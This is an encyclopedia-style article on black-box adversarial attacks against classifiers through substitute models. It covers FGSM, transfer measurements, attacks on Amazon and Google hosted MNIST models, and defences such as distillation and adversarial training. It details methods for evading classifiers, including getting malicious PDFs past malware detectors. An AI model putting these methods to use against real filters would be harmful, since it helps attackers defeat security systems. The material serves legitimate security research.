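# Black-box attacks on classifiers through substitute models

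## Adversarial examples and their transfer before 2016

In a substitute-model attack, an attacker fools a machine-learning classifier without seeing its internals. The attacker trains or chooses a substitute model, finds small changes to an input that make the substitute misclassify it, and sends the changed input to the target classifier, which often misclassifies it too. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers carried out such attacks on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, a commercial image tagger, and malware detectors. They built on a few years of earlier work, most of it on small images of handwritten digits.

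### Terms

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label. A neural network classifier computes one score per label, turns the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable label. Its loss, J(x, y), measures how badly it does on x when the right label is y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to y. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

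Training adjusts a model's parameters, also called weights, to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ(x, y). For each pixel, this gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients used in training, can also compute this one.

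An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it while a person still sees the right class. Researchers limit the change with a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow, measured in some norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Some researchers count the changed pixels instead. In MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 2.8 and an L1 norm of 78.4, while turning one black pixel white gives 1 in all three. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without its norm, and papers that use different norms are hard to compare.

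In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters of the model under attack, called the target, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access to neither. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) describe the black-box attacker in *Adversarial Examples* as a standard user who sees only the label or confidence score the target returns. This attacker can still craft examples on a local model, called a surrogate, and hope that they transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another. A surrogate trained on labels obtained by querying the target is called a substitute.

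An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label. The two are the same when there are only two classes, as in malware detection.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single gradient:

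x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Each pixel is brightened or darkened by ε, whichever raises the loss, so the L∞ norm of the change is ε. Only the sign of each gradient entry matters, so a pixel with little influence on the loss changes as much as one with a large influence. For a targeted attack on label t, the attacker subtracts instead: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)), which lowers the loss for t. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also describes an iterative version, which takes many small steps of this kind and clips the result after each one so that no pixel ends up more than ε from its original value.

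Why should such a crude step work? Goodfellow and colleagues start from a linear classifier, whose score is the dot product w·x of its weights with the input. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the best choice is η = ε · sign(w), because then every pixel pushes the score the same way. The shift is

w·η = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights, n their number and m their average size. The L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels there are, while the shift in the score grows in proportion to n. To put made-up numbers on it: with 784 weights of size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, one pixel moves the score by 0.005 and all of them together move it by 3.92. Random noise of the same size does far less, since its pushes mostly cancel. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.1 at the toss of a coin, the typical shift is 0.14.

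For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, no perturbation within the same L∞ budget increases the loss more than FGSM's. On such a model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Nearly all MNIST pixels represent either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits without difficulty.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common neural networks behave almost linearly because linear behaviour makes them easy to train, and that small input changes should therefore fool them as they fool linear models. They tested maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. At ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, and a softmax classifier (a linear model with ten classes) misclassified 99.9%. On CIFAR-10, a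 set of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1.

These error rates show that a linear step is enough to cause errors, but not that the network is linear over the length of that step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so one can compute exactly where one linear piece ends and the next begins on the line from a clean image to its adversarial version. The line crossed many pieces, and FGSM directions crossed more of them than random directions did. This rules out the strict form of the account, in which the network is linear around the input. A looser form remains possible, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, in which case the effects of many small pixel changes still add up. Measurements by Kurakin and colleagues on ImageNet,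 a large collection of photographs, hint that this form has limits too. The error under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% as ε rose from 2 to 32 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. If the network were close to linear over that whole range, a sixteenfold increase in ε should have raised the error more.

The saliency-map attack, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), computes how each output of the model responds to each input feature and ranks the features by how much changing them would help the attacker. It sets the top one or two features to their maximum value, then repeats the calculation on the altered input.

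### Three ways to count transfer

Papers on transfer report similar-looking percentages that measure different things. The simplest is the target's raw error, the share of all adversarial inputs that the target misclassifies. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) instead reports the target's accuracy on these inputs, so a low number means good transfer. For targeted attacks, it reports the matching rate, the share of targeted examples to which a model gives the attacker's chosen label.

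A stricter count leaves out every input that can't tell us anything about transfer. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, keep an input only if both models classified the clean version correctly and the altered version fooled the surrogate, and ask how often the target errs on what remains. *Transfer rate* below means this quantity. With F for the surrogate, G for the target and x′ for the example made on F, it is a conditional probability:

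P[ G(x′) ≠ y, given that F(x) = G(x) = y and F(x′) ≠ y ]

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the same definition and explains why the probability is conditional. The joint probability of all these events also depends on how accurate the two models are and on how well the attack works on the surrogate, so it can't be compared across experiments.

A hypothetical example shows the differences. An attacker makes one targeted adversarial example from each of 100 images. Before the attack, the surrogate classifies all 100 images correctly and the target classifies 80 correctly. The attack makes the surrogate misclassify 50 images, of which the target originally had 40 right and 10 wrong. The target now misclassifies 30 of those 40, and gives 10 of the 30 the attacker's chosen label. It still misclassifies the 20 images it originally had wrong, but never with the attacker's label.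 It classifies the other 50 correctly.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error of the target | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Matching rate | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Transfer rate | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Joint probability | 30 of 100 | 30% |

Twenty percentage points of the raw error predate the attack. The transfer rate excludes them. It also leaves out the attack's failures on the surrogate, which is why it is the highest figure here. Those failures matter to an attacker who has to get one particular file or picture past a filter, so a high transfer rate alone overstates the attacker's chances.

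Other papers use looser variants. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls its measure the fooling rate and divides by all examples that fooled the surrogate, whether or not the target classified the clean image correctly. In the invented case, that gives 40 of 50, or 80%. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) divides by the inputs that both models classified correctly, whether or not the attack fooled the surrogate, which gives 30 of 80, or 37.5%. Liu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing 100 test images that all five of their models classify correctly. This removes clean errors, so raw error equals transfer rate whenever the attack fools the surrogate on every image.

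### Transfer between networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and tested whether such examples transfer between networks. Their attack is older and slower than FGSM. Given an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they sought the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that the model labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, to minimise c‖r‖ plus the loss for label l, and searched for a value of c at which the label changed.

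They trained six models on MNIST: three linear softmax classifiers with different amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), two sigmoid networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each, and a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its input. For each model, they altered the training images until its accuracy on them was zero, then fed the altered images to the other five. They report raw error, which needs to be compared with the error on clean images and under random noise, so the table below lists all three for some of the pairs. Distortion is the root mean square change per pixel; multiplying it by 28, the square root of the number of pixels (784), gives the L2 norm.

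| Crafted on | Distortion | Fed to | Error | Clean error | Error under noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 200-unit network | 6.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 100-unit network | 20.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 100-unit network | 9.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | Linear, weak decay | 28.9% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | Linear, strongest decay | 21.1% | 21.2% | 18.3% |
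| Linear, strongest decay | 0.14 | 100-unit network | 48.1% | 0% | 0% |

The top rows give convincing evidence of transfer. Both sigmoid networks classify every clean training image correctly and withstand noise larger than the adversarial change, yet each misclassifies some of the images that Szegedy and colleagues had altered to fool the other. The effect is modest at this distortion. The fifth row shows no transfer, despite its 21.1% error rate, once one subtracts the clean error. The 48.1% in the bottom row is partly due to the size of the distortion, which is more than twice that of the examples in the first row.

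In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two non-overlapping halves. They trained two networks of different shapes on one half and a third network, with the same shape as one of the first two, on the other half. This time they altered test images. All three networks had error rates of about 2% on the unaltered images. Examples made for the first network, at a distortion of about 0.06, fooled the second 26.2% of the time and the third 5.9% of the time. Random noise of the same size produced error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%. When the same perturbations were scaled up to a distortion of 0.1, the rates for the second and third networks rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still caused fewer than 3% errors.

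The jump in transfer from enlarging the perturbation is the paper's most useful result for an attacker. The smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate ends just beyond the surrogate's decision boundary, the surface where its label changes, and the target's boundary may lie slightly further out. A larger perturbation is somewhat more visible but transfers much more often. These results came from networks without convolutional layers, on the small greyscale digits of MNIST. Szegedy and colleagues also made adversarial examples for AlexNet, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, but they reported transfer rates only for MNIST.

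Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They suggested that these examples might form a set that has extremely low probability but is dense, as the rational numbers are among the reals, so that one lies close to nearly every test image. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this didn't explain transfer, since it was unclear why two very irregular models would have the same tiny pockets. They argued that the direction of the perturbation is what matters, and that any perturbation with a positive dot product with the gradient works if it is large enough. When they increased ε along the FGSM direction for one MNIST digit, the model misclassified the digit over long, unbroken ranges of ε. If so, two models that learned similar weights would fail in the same broad regions.

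Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to explain why models often agree on the wrong label. They proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier, which is linear, and to a shallow RBF network, which is far from linear because its units respond only to inputs near a stored centre. Among examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of that gap reflects how often each model errs at all. When both models in a pair erred, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network 54.3%. Guesses spread evenly over the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. The linear classifier agrees most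 often, as the hypothesis predicts, but the RBF network also agrees well above chance, and they acknowledge that their hypothesis leaves some of the shared mistakes unexplained.

They also tested an averaged ensemble of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. At ε = 0.25, examples made on a single member produced an error of 87.9% on the whole ensemble, against 91.1% for examples made on the ensemble itself. Averaging near-copies of a model therefore offers almost no protection. They also tried adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The resulting network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM examples made on itself and 19.6% of those made on an ordinary network. The ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of the examples made on the adversarially trained one.

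### A surrogate from 100 files

In security research, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 conference paper whose online version dates from 2017. Their detectors compute a score g(x), which is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. To make a malicious file score as low as possible, the attacker follows the gradient of g downhill, up to a maximum distance from the original file.

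The detectors represent a PDF as a list of counts, one for each keyword in the file's internal structure. An attack has to work both on these counts (feature space) and on the file itself (problem space). The modified file must still be able to do harm, just as an altered image of a digit must still look like that digit to a person. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt it, whereas adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues allowed counts only to rise and measured the change by the number of added keywords (an L1 norm). They computed the attack on the counts and argued that a real file could be changed to match, for instance by adding comments or pages.

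One experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign files, split five times into 500 for training and 500 for testing. An attacker with perfect knowledge of the target could get nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes with the widest possible margin, by adding between 5 and 10 keywords. Misses were counted at a threshold where the detector raised false alarms on 0.5% of benign files.

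In the limited-knowledge attack, the attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, but not its parameters or training data. The attacker drew 100 files from the test half, a fifth as many as the target had trained on. The target labeled these files, and the attacker trained a surrogate of the same type on them. Biggio and colleagues report that attacks made on this surrogate evaded the target with a probability "only slightly lower" than attacks with perfect knowledge. They plot the rates for up to 50 added keywords but do not tabulate them.

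Neural networks resisted the attack at first in both settings, in large part because it lacked a usable gradient. Far from the decision boundary, a network's score is almost flat, so gradient descent stalls. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards resemblance to known benign files, which allowed the descent to continue. The same term made linear detectors harder to evade, because it led the attacker along a less direct path.

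The limited-knowledge attacker comes close to the substitute attacks of 2016, since he sent queries to the target. But the labels he got back mattered little, because the targets classified almost all of the files correctly. Biggio and colleagues got similar results with the true labels. The attacker did need real files from the same population as the target's training data. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* describes a similar dependence for surrogates in general, saying that their success depends on the quality and size of the data the attacker collects and on how well his network suits the task. Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues avoided this problem because they trained every model themselves on MNIST. Outside the laboratory, an attacker on a neural network still needed either the model itself or his own labelled training set.

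## Other classifier types and the Amazon and Google services (May 2016)

An attacker who has no labelled training set can have the target model label his images, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. The first version of that paper, from February 2016, dealt almost entirely with neural networks. But an attacker who faces a commercial service often can't tell what kind of model it runs. In May, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) studied other kinds in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. They measured transfer between five types of classifier on MNIST, then attacked models that Amazon and Google had trained and hosted for them.

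The five types were:

- a neural network, with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones;
- logistic regression, here with ten classes, which scores each digit by a weighted sum of the pixels;
- a linear support vector machine (SVM), the wide-margin classifier from the PDF attacks, which also uses weighted sums;
- a decision tree, which compares one pixel at a time with a threshold and follows the answers down to a leaf that holds a label;
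- nearest neighbours, which finds the training image most similar to the input and returns its label.

### Attacking a model that has no gradient

Neural networks and logistic regression have gradients, so FGSM works on them directly. For the SVM, Papernot and colleagues stepped straight towards the decision boundary:

x′ = x − ε · w/‖w‖₂

where w holds the weights for the digit that the SVM currently sees. The L2 norm of this change is ε, whereas in FGSM ε is the L∞ norm.

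FGSM doesn't work on a decision tree because it needs a nonzero gradient. A tiny change to a pixel almost never crosses one of the tree's thresholds, so the output stays constant and the gradient is zero. An attacker who has the tree can search it instead, starting at the leaf the image reaches and moving up until a branch leads to a different label. The attacker then changes only the pixels that the tree tests on the way to that label, usually a tiny share of the image.

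Nearest neighbours has the same flat output, so Papernot and colleagues built a smooth version of the classifier. In it, every training image z counts toward its own label with a weight proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖²), which gives the most weight to images close to the input x. They used the gradient of this smooth version to run FGSM, then gave the resulting images to the ordinary classifier.

In a substitute attack, the attacker computes every gradient on the substitute and uses the target only to get labels. The substitute has to be differentiable, but the target can be any classifier that returns a label. For example, a neural network trained on a decision tree's labels is a smooth copy of the tree. Where the tree jumps from "3" to "8" at a threshold, the network's probabilities change gradually, and the attacker can use their slope to choose which pixels to change. Whether the tree also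 misclassifies the altered image depends on how closely the network's decision boundary follows the tree's.

### Transfer within one technique

In the first of their two transfer studies, Papernot and colleagues split 50,000 MNIST training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each of five types on each set. They used each of the 25 models to make 10,000 adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the other four models of the same type. The transfer rates are raw error rates on these examples.

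Logistic regression did worst, with each model misclassifying more than 94% of the adversarial examples made on any other logistic regression model. Neural networks misclassified at least 49% of those made on other neural networks. Transfer was weaker between SVMs, between decision trees and between nearest-neighbour classifiers. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the SVM's wide margin might protect it, and that decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers might benefit from having no gradient.

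Perturbation size offers a simpler explanation for the SVMs. Papernot and colleagues tuned each attack until nearly every image fooled the model it was made for, which took ε = 0.3 for FGSM and ε = 1.5 for the SVM attack. A change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels has an L2 norm of 8.4. Many pixels are already black and can't get darker, so the real figure is lower, but still several times the SVM's 1.5. In their second study, they matched the sizes by raising the SVM's ε to 5. The SVM examples in the first study were therefore much closer to the originals, and Szegedy and colleagues had already found that small perturbations transfer less often than large ones. The tree attack also keeps its changes small, because it stops as soon as the label changes. Nearest neighbours is a better case for real resistance, since its examples came from FGSM at the same ε as the networks'.

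### Transfer across techniques

In the second study, Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each of the five types on all 50,000 images, then tested each model on the adversarial examples made using the others. They also tested a vote among the five models, which chose the most common answer and broke ties by choosing the lowest tied digit.

The decision tree was the most vulnerable, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29% depending on which model the examples came from. The neural network was the most resistant, with error rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. Logistic regression made a good surrogate, as the SVM misclassified 91.43% of its examples and the tree 87.42%. The ensemble, which predicts by vote, misclassified at most 44.14%, also on examples from logistic regression. This is about half the error rate of the SVM or the tree, probably because models that err don't always choose the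 same wrong digit, and the network and nearest neighbours often still chose the right one.

Because there was only one model per type, these ranges include each model's error on examples crafted on that same model, which is a direct attack and not transfer. The network's 38.27% is probably such a case. If so, FGSM at ε = 0.25 failed on most images even with full access to the network, and part of the network's apparent resistance to transfer is resistance to FGSM.

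The perturbations also differed in size. Papernot and colleagues matched the average L1 norm at 11.5% for the other attacks, but they couldn't adjust the tree attack, whose changes averaged 1.05%, about a tenth as much. The low transfer of examples made on the tree is therefore weak evidence of how well trees work as surrogates. This doesn't affect the results for the tree as a target, because the perturbations made on logistic regression averaged 11.5%.

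Papernot and colleagues did not compare these errors with errors under random noise, which matters for a decision tree because noise can also push pixels across its thresholds. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) later made this comparison for SVMs and neural networks. Adversarial examples made on networks fooled SVMs far more often than random perturbations did, but those made on SVMs fooled networks only slightly more often than random perturbations did.

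### Fewer queries for a better copy

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the attacker has the target label a small set of starting images and trains a substitute on those labels. In each round after that, he adds one new image for every image he has, gets the target's labels for the new ones and retrains the substitute. He makes each new image by moving an existing one a step of size λ along the sign of the gradient of the substitute's output for the label the target gave the existing one. Papernot and colleagues changed this in two ways.

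The first change, the periodic step size, reverses the step every τ rounds. In round ρ, counting from zero, the step is

λ_ρ = λ · (−1)^⌊ρ/τ⌋

where ⌊ρ/τ⌋ is ρ/τ rounded down. With λ = 0.1 and τ = 3, the step is +0.1 for three rounds, −0.1 for the next three, and so on. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, whose later version also covers this work, offers a tentative reason for the benefit. After a few steps in the same direction, pixel values leave the allowed range and the attacker has to clip them. Nine steps of 0.1 could take a pixel almost all the way from black to white. The formula suggests another reason. A positive step makes the substitute more confident in the target's label, while a negative one moves the image towards the boundary, where the attacker most needs the target's answers.

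The second change reduces the number of queries. Since every image produces a new one, the set doubles in each round, and n starting images lead to n · 2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. Papernot and colleagues let the set double for the first σ rounds, then created new images from only κ existing ones per round, picked by reservoir sampling. This method fills a reservoir with the first κ images in the list, then goes through the rest, letting the i-th image replace a random one in the reservoir with probability κ/i. Every image in a list of N has the same chance of selection, κ/N (the paper mistakenly gives 1/N). Reservoir sampling is designed for lists of unknown length, but an attacker knows how many images he has, so any other uniform random draw would work equally well.

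The number of queries falls to

n · 2^σ + κ · (ρ − σ)

With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ten rounds, the total is 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries. Doubling in every round would take 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 queries.

Papernot and colleagues measured how closely each substitute copied its target by counting how often the two gave the same label to MNIST test images. The table shows the percentage of matching labels at ρ = 9, with λ = 0.1 and τ = 3.

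| Substitute | Network target | Logistic regression target | SVM target | Tree target | Nearest-neighbour target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, original method | 78.01 | 82.17 | 79.68 | 62.75 | 81.83 |
| Network, periodic step | 89.28 | 89.16 | 83.79 | 61.10 | 85.67 |
| Network, periodic step and sampling | 82.90 | 83.33 | 77.22 | 48.62 | 82.46 |
| Logistic regression, original method | 64.93 | 72.00 | 71.56 | 38.44 | 70.74 |
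| Logistic regression, periodic step | 69.20 | 84.01 | 82.19 | 34.14 | 71.02 |
| Logistic regression, periodic step and sampling | 67.85 | 78.94 | 79.20 | 41.93 | 70.92 |

The periodic step helped against every target except the tree. Adding sampling usually reduced the gain. Papernot and colleagues describe the combination as still better than the original method, but with network substitutes it did better against only three of the five targets and worse against the SVM and the tree.

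The decision tree was the hardest to copy, with substitutes matching at most 62.75% of its labels. Papernot and colleagues did not use these substitutes to attack it, so the evidence that trees can be attacked comes from the transfer study, where the surrogates were trained on 50,000 correctly labelled images. They also tried SVMs as substitutes, and adapted the way of making new images to them. An SVM matched 79.80% of another SVM's labels but only about 12% of those from the network or from logistic regression, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. For the attacks on hosted models, they used networks and logistic regression as substitutes.

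### The attacks on Amazon and Google

Amazon Machine Learning and the Google Cloud Prediction API automatically trained classifiers on customers' uploaded data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training set to each service and left Amazon's settings at their defaults. The resulting models had test accuracies of 92.17% on Amazon and 92% on Google. Amazon's service also returned confidence scores, which the researchers ignored.

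They began each substitute with 100 images from the MNIST test set. Once it was trained, they made 10,000 adversarial examples on it from the test set, using FGSM with ε = 0.3, and sent them to the hosted model. These are the shares that the hosted models misclassified:

| Queries for training | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
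|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with periodic step and sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The formulas give query counts of 100 × 2³ = 800, 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400, and 800 + 400 × 3 = 2,000. The best-known results, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, took only 800 queries. Using 2,000 queries instead of 6,400 lowered the Amazon results by about one point or less. On Google, it lowered the result by more than five points with the network substitute and raised it by more than five with logistic regression. Papernot and colleagues report a single figure for each combination, so it is hard to know how much of these differences is due to chance.

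All the rates are raw errors, so they can include some of the roughly 8% of images that each model got wrong before the attack. This inflates the results only slightly. Amazon's model misclassified 783 of the 10,000 clean images and 9,619 of the altered ones. Even if all 783 were still wrong after the attack, the other 8,836 errors would be 95.9% of the images the model originally got right. The same calculation for Google gives at least 88%. The size of the perturbation is a more serious reservation, because ε = 0.3 is almost a third of the full range from black to white. A change that large leaves a digit readable but would be conspicuous in a photograph.

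*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* calls its tests on hosted models "the first correctly blinded experiments" on adversarial examples as a security risk. Papernot and colleagues had no access to the models' parameters or the training process, and they did not know what type of model either service used. Afterwards, to explain their results, they checked Amazon's documentation and found that its model was multinomial logistic regression, the same type as one of their substitutes. The Amazon attack was therefore a transfer from one logistic regression model to another, for which they had measured rates above 94% at the same ε. They never learned what type of model Google used. They suspected that it was also shallow, and its 92% accuracy is about what logistic regression reaches on MNIST. The two attacks show that an attacker can succeed without knowing the model type, but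 they are weak evidence that such an attack would succeed against a hosted deep network.

Liu and colleagues objected that only the model and the training process were a black box, because the attacker controlled both the training set and the test set. In their own attack on Clarifai, a commercial image tagger, they knew neither the training data nor the full set of labels. The objection is accurate, though the substitutes learned from 100 test images, synthetic images derived from those, and the target's outputs, and never used the uploaded training images.

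Controlling the data still made the attack easier. Papernot and colleagues knew that the target had exactly ten labels and took 28 × 28 greyscale images, and they drew both their starting images and the images they attacked from the collection the target had been built to classify. An outsider would have to discover or guess much of this. The targets were also models on the researchers' own accounts, not products anyone relied on. The services had trained them through an automated process that gave customers few ways to strengthen them.

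## Defences that hide gradients (2016 to 2018)

The Amazon and Google models had no defence against adversarial examples. To test whether a defence would stop a substitute attack, Papernot and colleagues also attacked models with the two defences that had the best results at the time, defensive distillation and adversarial training. They trained most of these targets themselves, because the hosted services supported neither defence properly.

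Researchers argued that many defences work by gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker but leaves the decision boundary about where it was. A defender can do this on purpose or by accident. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) lists three ways: removing the gradients, making them too small, or adding noise.

The adversarial examples still exist, but the target's gradient no longer leads to them. A substitute avoids this problem because it learns from the target's labels, which depend only on which side of the boundary an input falls. It learns roughly the same boundary, and ordinary training gives it usable gradients. The decision tree in the transfer study also lacked a useful gradient, but it still misclassified transferred examples.

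### Defensive distillation

Distillation changes the softmax function, the last step of a network, which turns its scores z (called logits) into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Papernot and others proposed distillation as a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Ordinary networks use a temperature of T = 1, and a higher T brings the output probabilities closer together. The defender trains a network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. He then trains a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 before use. With T = 100, the success rate of the targeted saliency-map attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and others explained that training at a high temperature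 makes the network smoother and so less sensitive to small changes in the input.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a different cause. A network trained at T = 100 offsets the division by T with logits about 100 times larger. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

Suppose, for illustration, that the right label's logit is 10 above the others in an ordinary network. Each wrong label then gets a probability of roughly e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. In the distilled network, the logits are 100 times larger, so the gap is 1,000, and standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is pᵢ − 1 for the right label and pᵢ for every other label, where pᵢ is the label's probability. With the probabilities rounded to 1 and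 0, every entry is zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. But multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so an attacker who sees only labels gets the same answers as before.

Papernot and colleagues distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100 and attacked each with FGSM over a range of ε. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to the distilled networks, but succeeded at every temperature when they used a substitute to craft the adversarial examples. They plot the success rates but don't tabulate them.

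A white-box attacker can also repair the direct attack. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and slightly modified the saliency-map attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86%, changing 45 pixels on average. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner report that dividing by T does not make FGSM work, and that they cannot explain why. Vanishing gradients are therefore not the only reason direct FGSM fails.

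In the same paper, Carlini and Wagner also attacked distillation through transfer, without needing queries to train a substitute. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and made targeted examples on the first. They altered each image until the chosen wrong label's logit exceeded every other by a margin κ. As κ increased from 0 to 20, the transfer rate to an ordinary second network rose to nearly 100%. When the second network was distilled, the rate still reached 100%, but only at κ = 40. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence show that high-confidence examples from an undefended model fail to transfer to the defended one.

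### Adversarial training and the diagnostic rule

Adversarial training needs new adversarial examples at every step, which Google's service could not generate. Papernot and colleagues approximated the method on that service by occasionally adding many adversarial examples to the training data. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of clean images and 100% of the adversarial images made using a substitute. To test adversarial training properly, they trained MNIST networks locally and added FGSM examples after each batch. The table compares FGSM run directly on the target with FGSM run on a substitute.

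| ε in training | ε in the attack | Direct attack | Substitute attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

In the first two rows, the attacker does better without access to the target's parameters. A white-box attacker can always ignore the parameters and train a substitute too, so the best white-box attack should be at least as strong as any black-box one. When a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack was not the strongest available, and a masked gradient is a likely reason. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network had shown the same pattern in 2014, making slightly more errors on adversarial examples made on an ordinary network than on those made on itself.

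The substitute attack failed against the network trained at ε = 0.3. Its examples fooled the substitute more than 93% of the time, so the failure was in transferring them to the network. At an attack ε of 0.4, the direct attack did better, as expected, succeeding almost three times as often as the substitute attack. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training against small perturbations only masks the gradient, while training against larger ones prevents the black-box attack. Their evidence for the second claim is thin because every attack in the table is FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and a network that resists one step can still be easy to fool with many small ones.

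Single-step training can produce this kind of network, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there points in a poor direction and FGSM produces weak examples. They studied an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They measured the cosine similarity between the single-step perturbation and one found in many steps, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. Unlike distillation, adversarial training had not made the gradient small. Its average norm was 0.17, against 0.10 for the ordinary network.

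Kurakin and colleagues had expected their network to resist black-box attacks too. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with a variant of FGSM that steps towards the least likely label, at ε = 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 256. The table gives each target network's raw error on examples made on the target itself and on examples made on the most successful of four other networks.

| Target | Made on the target | Best transferred |
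|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 39.2% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 31.0% |

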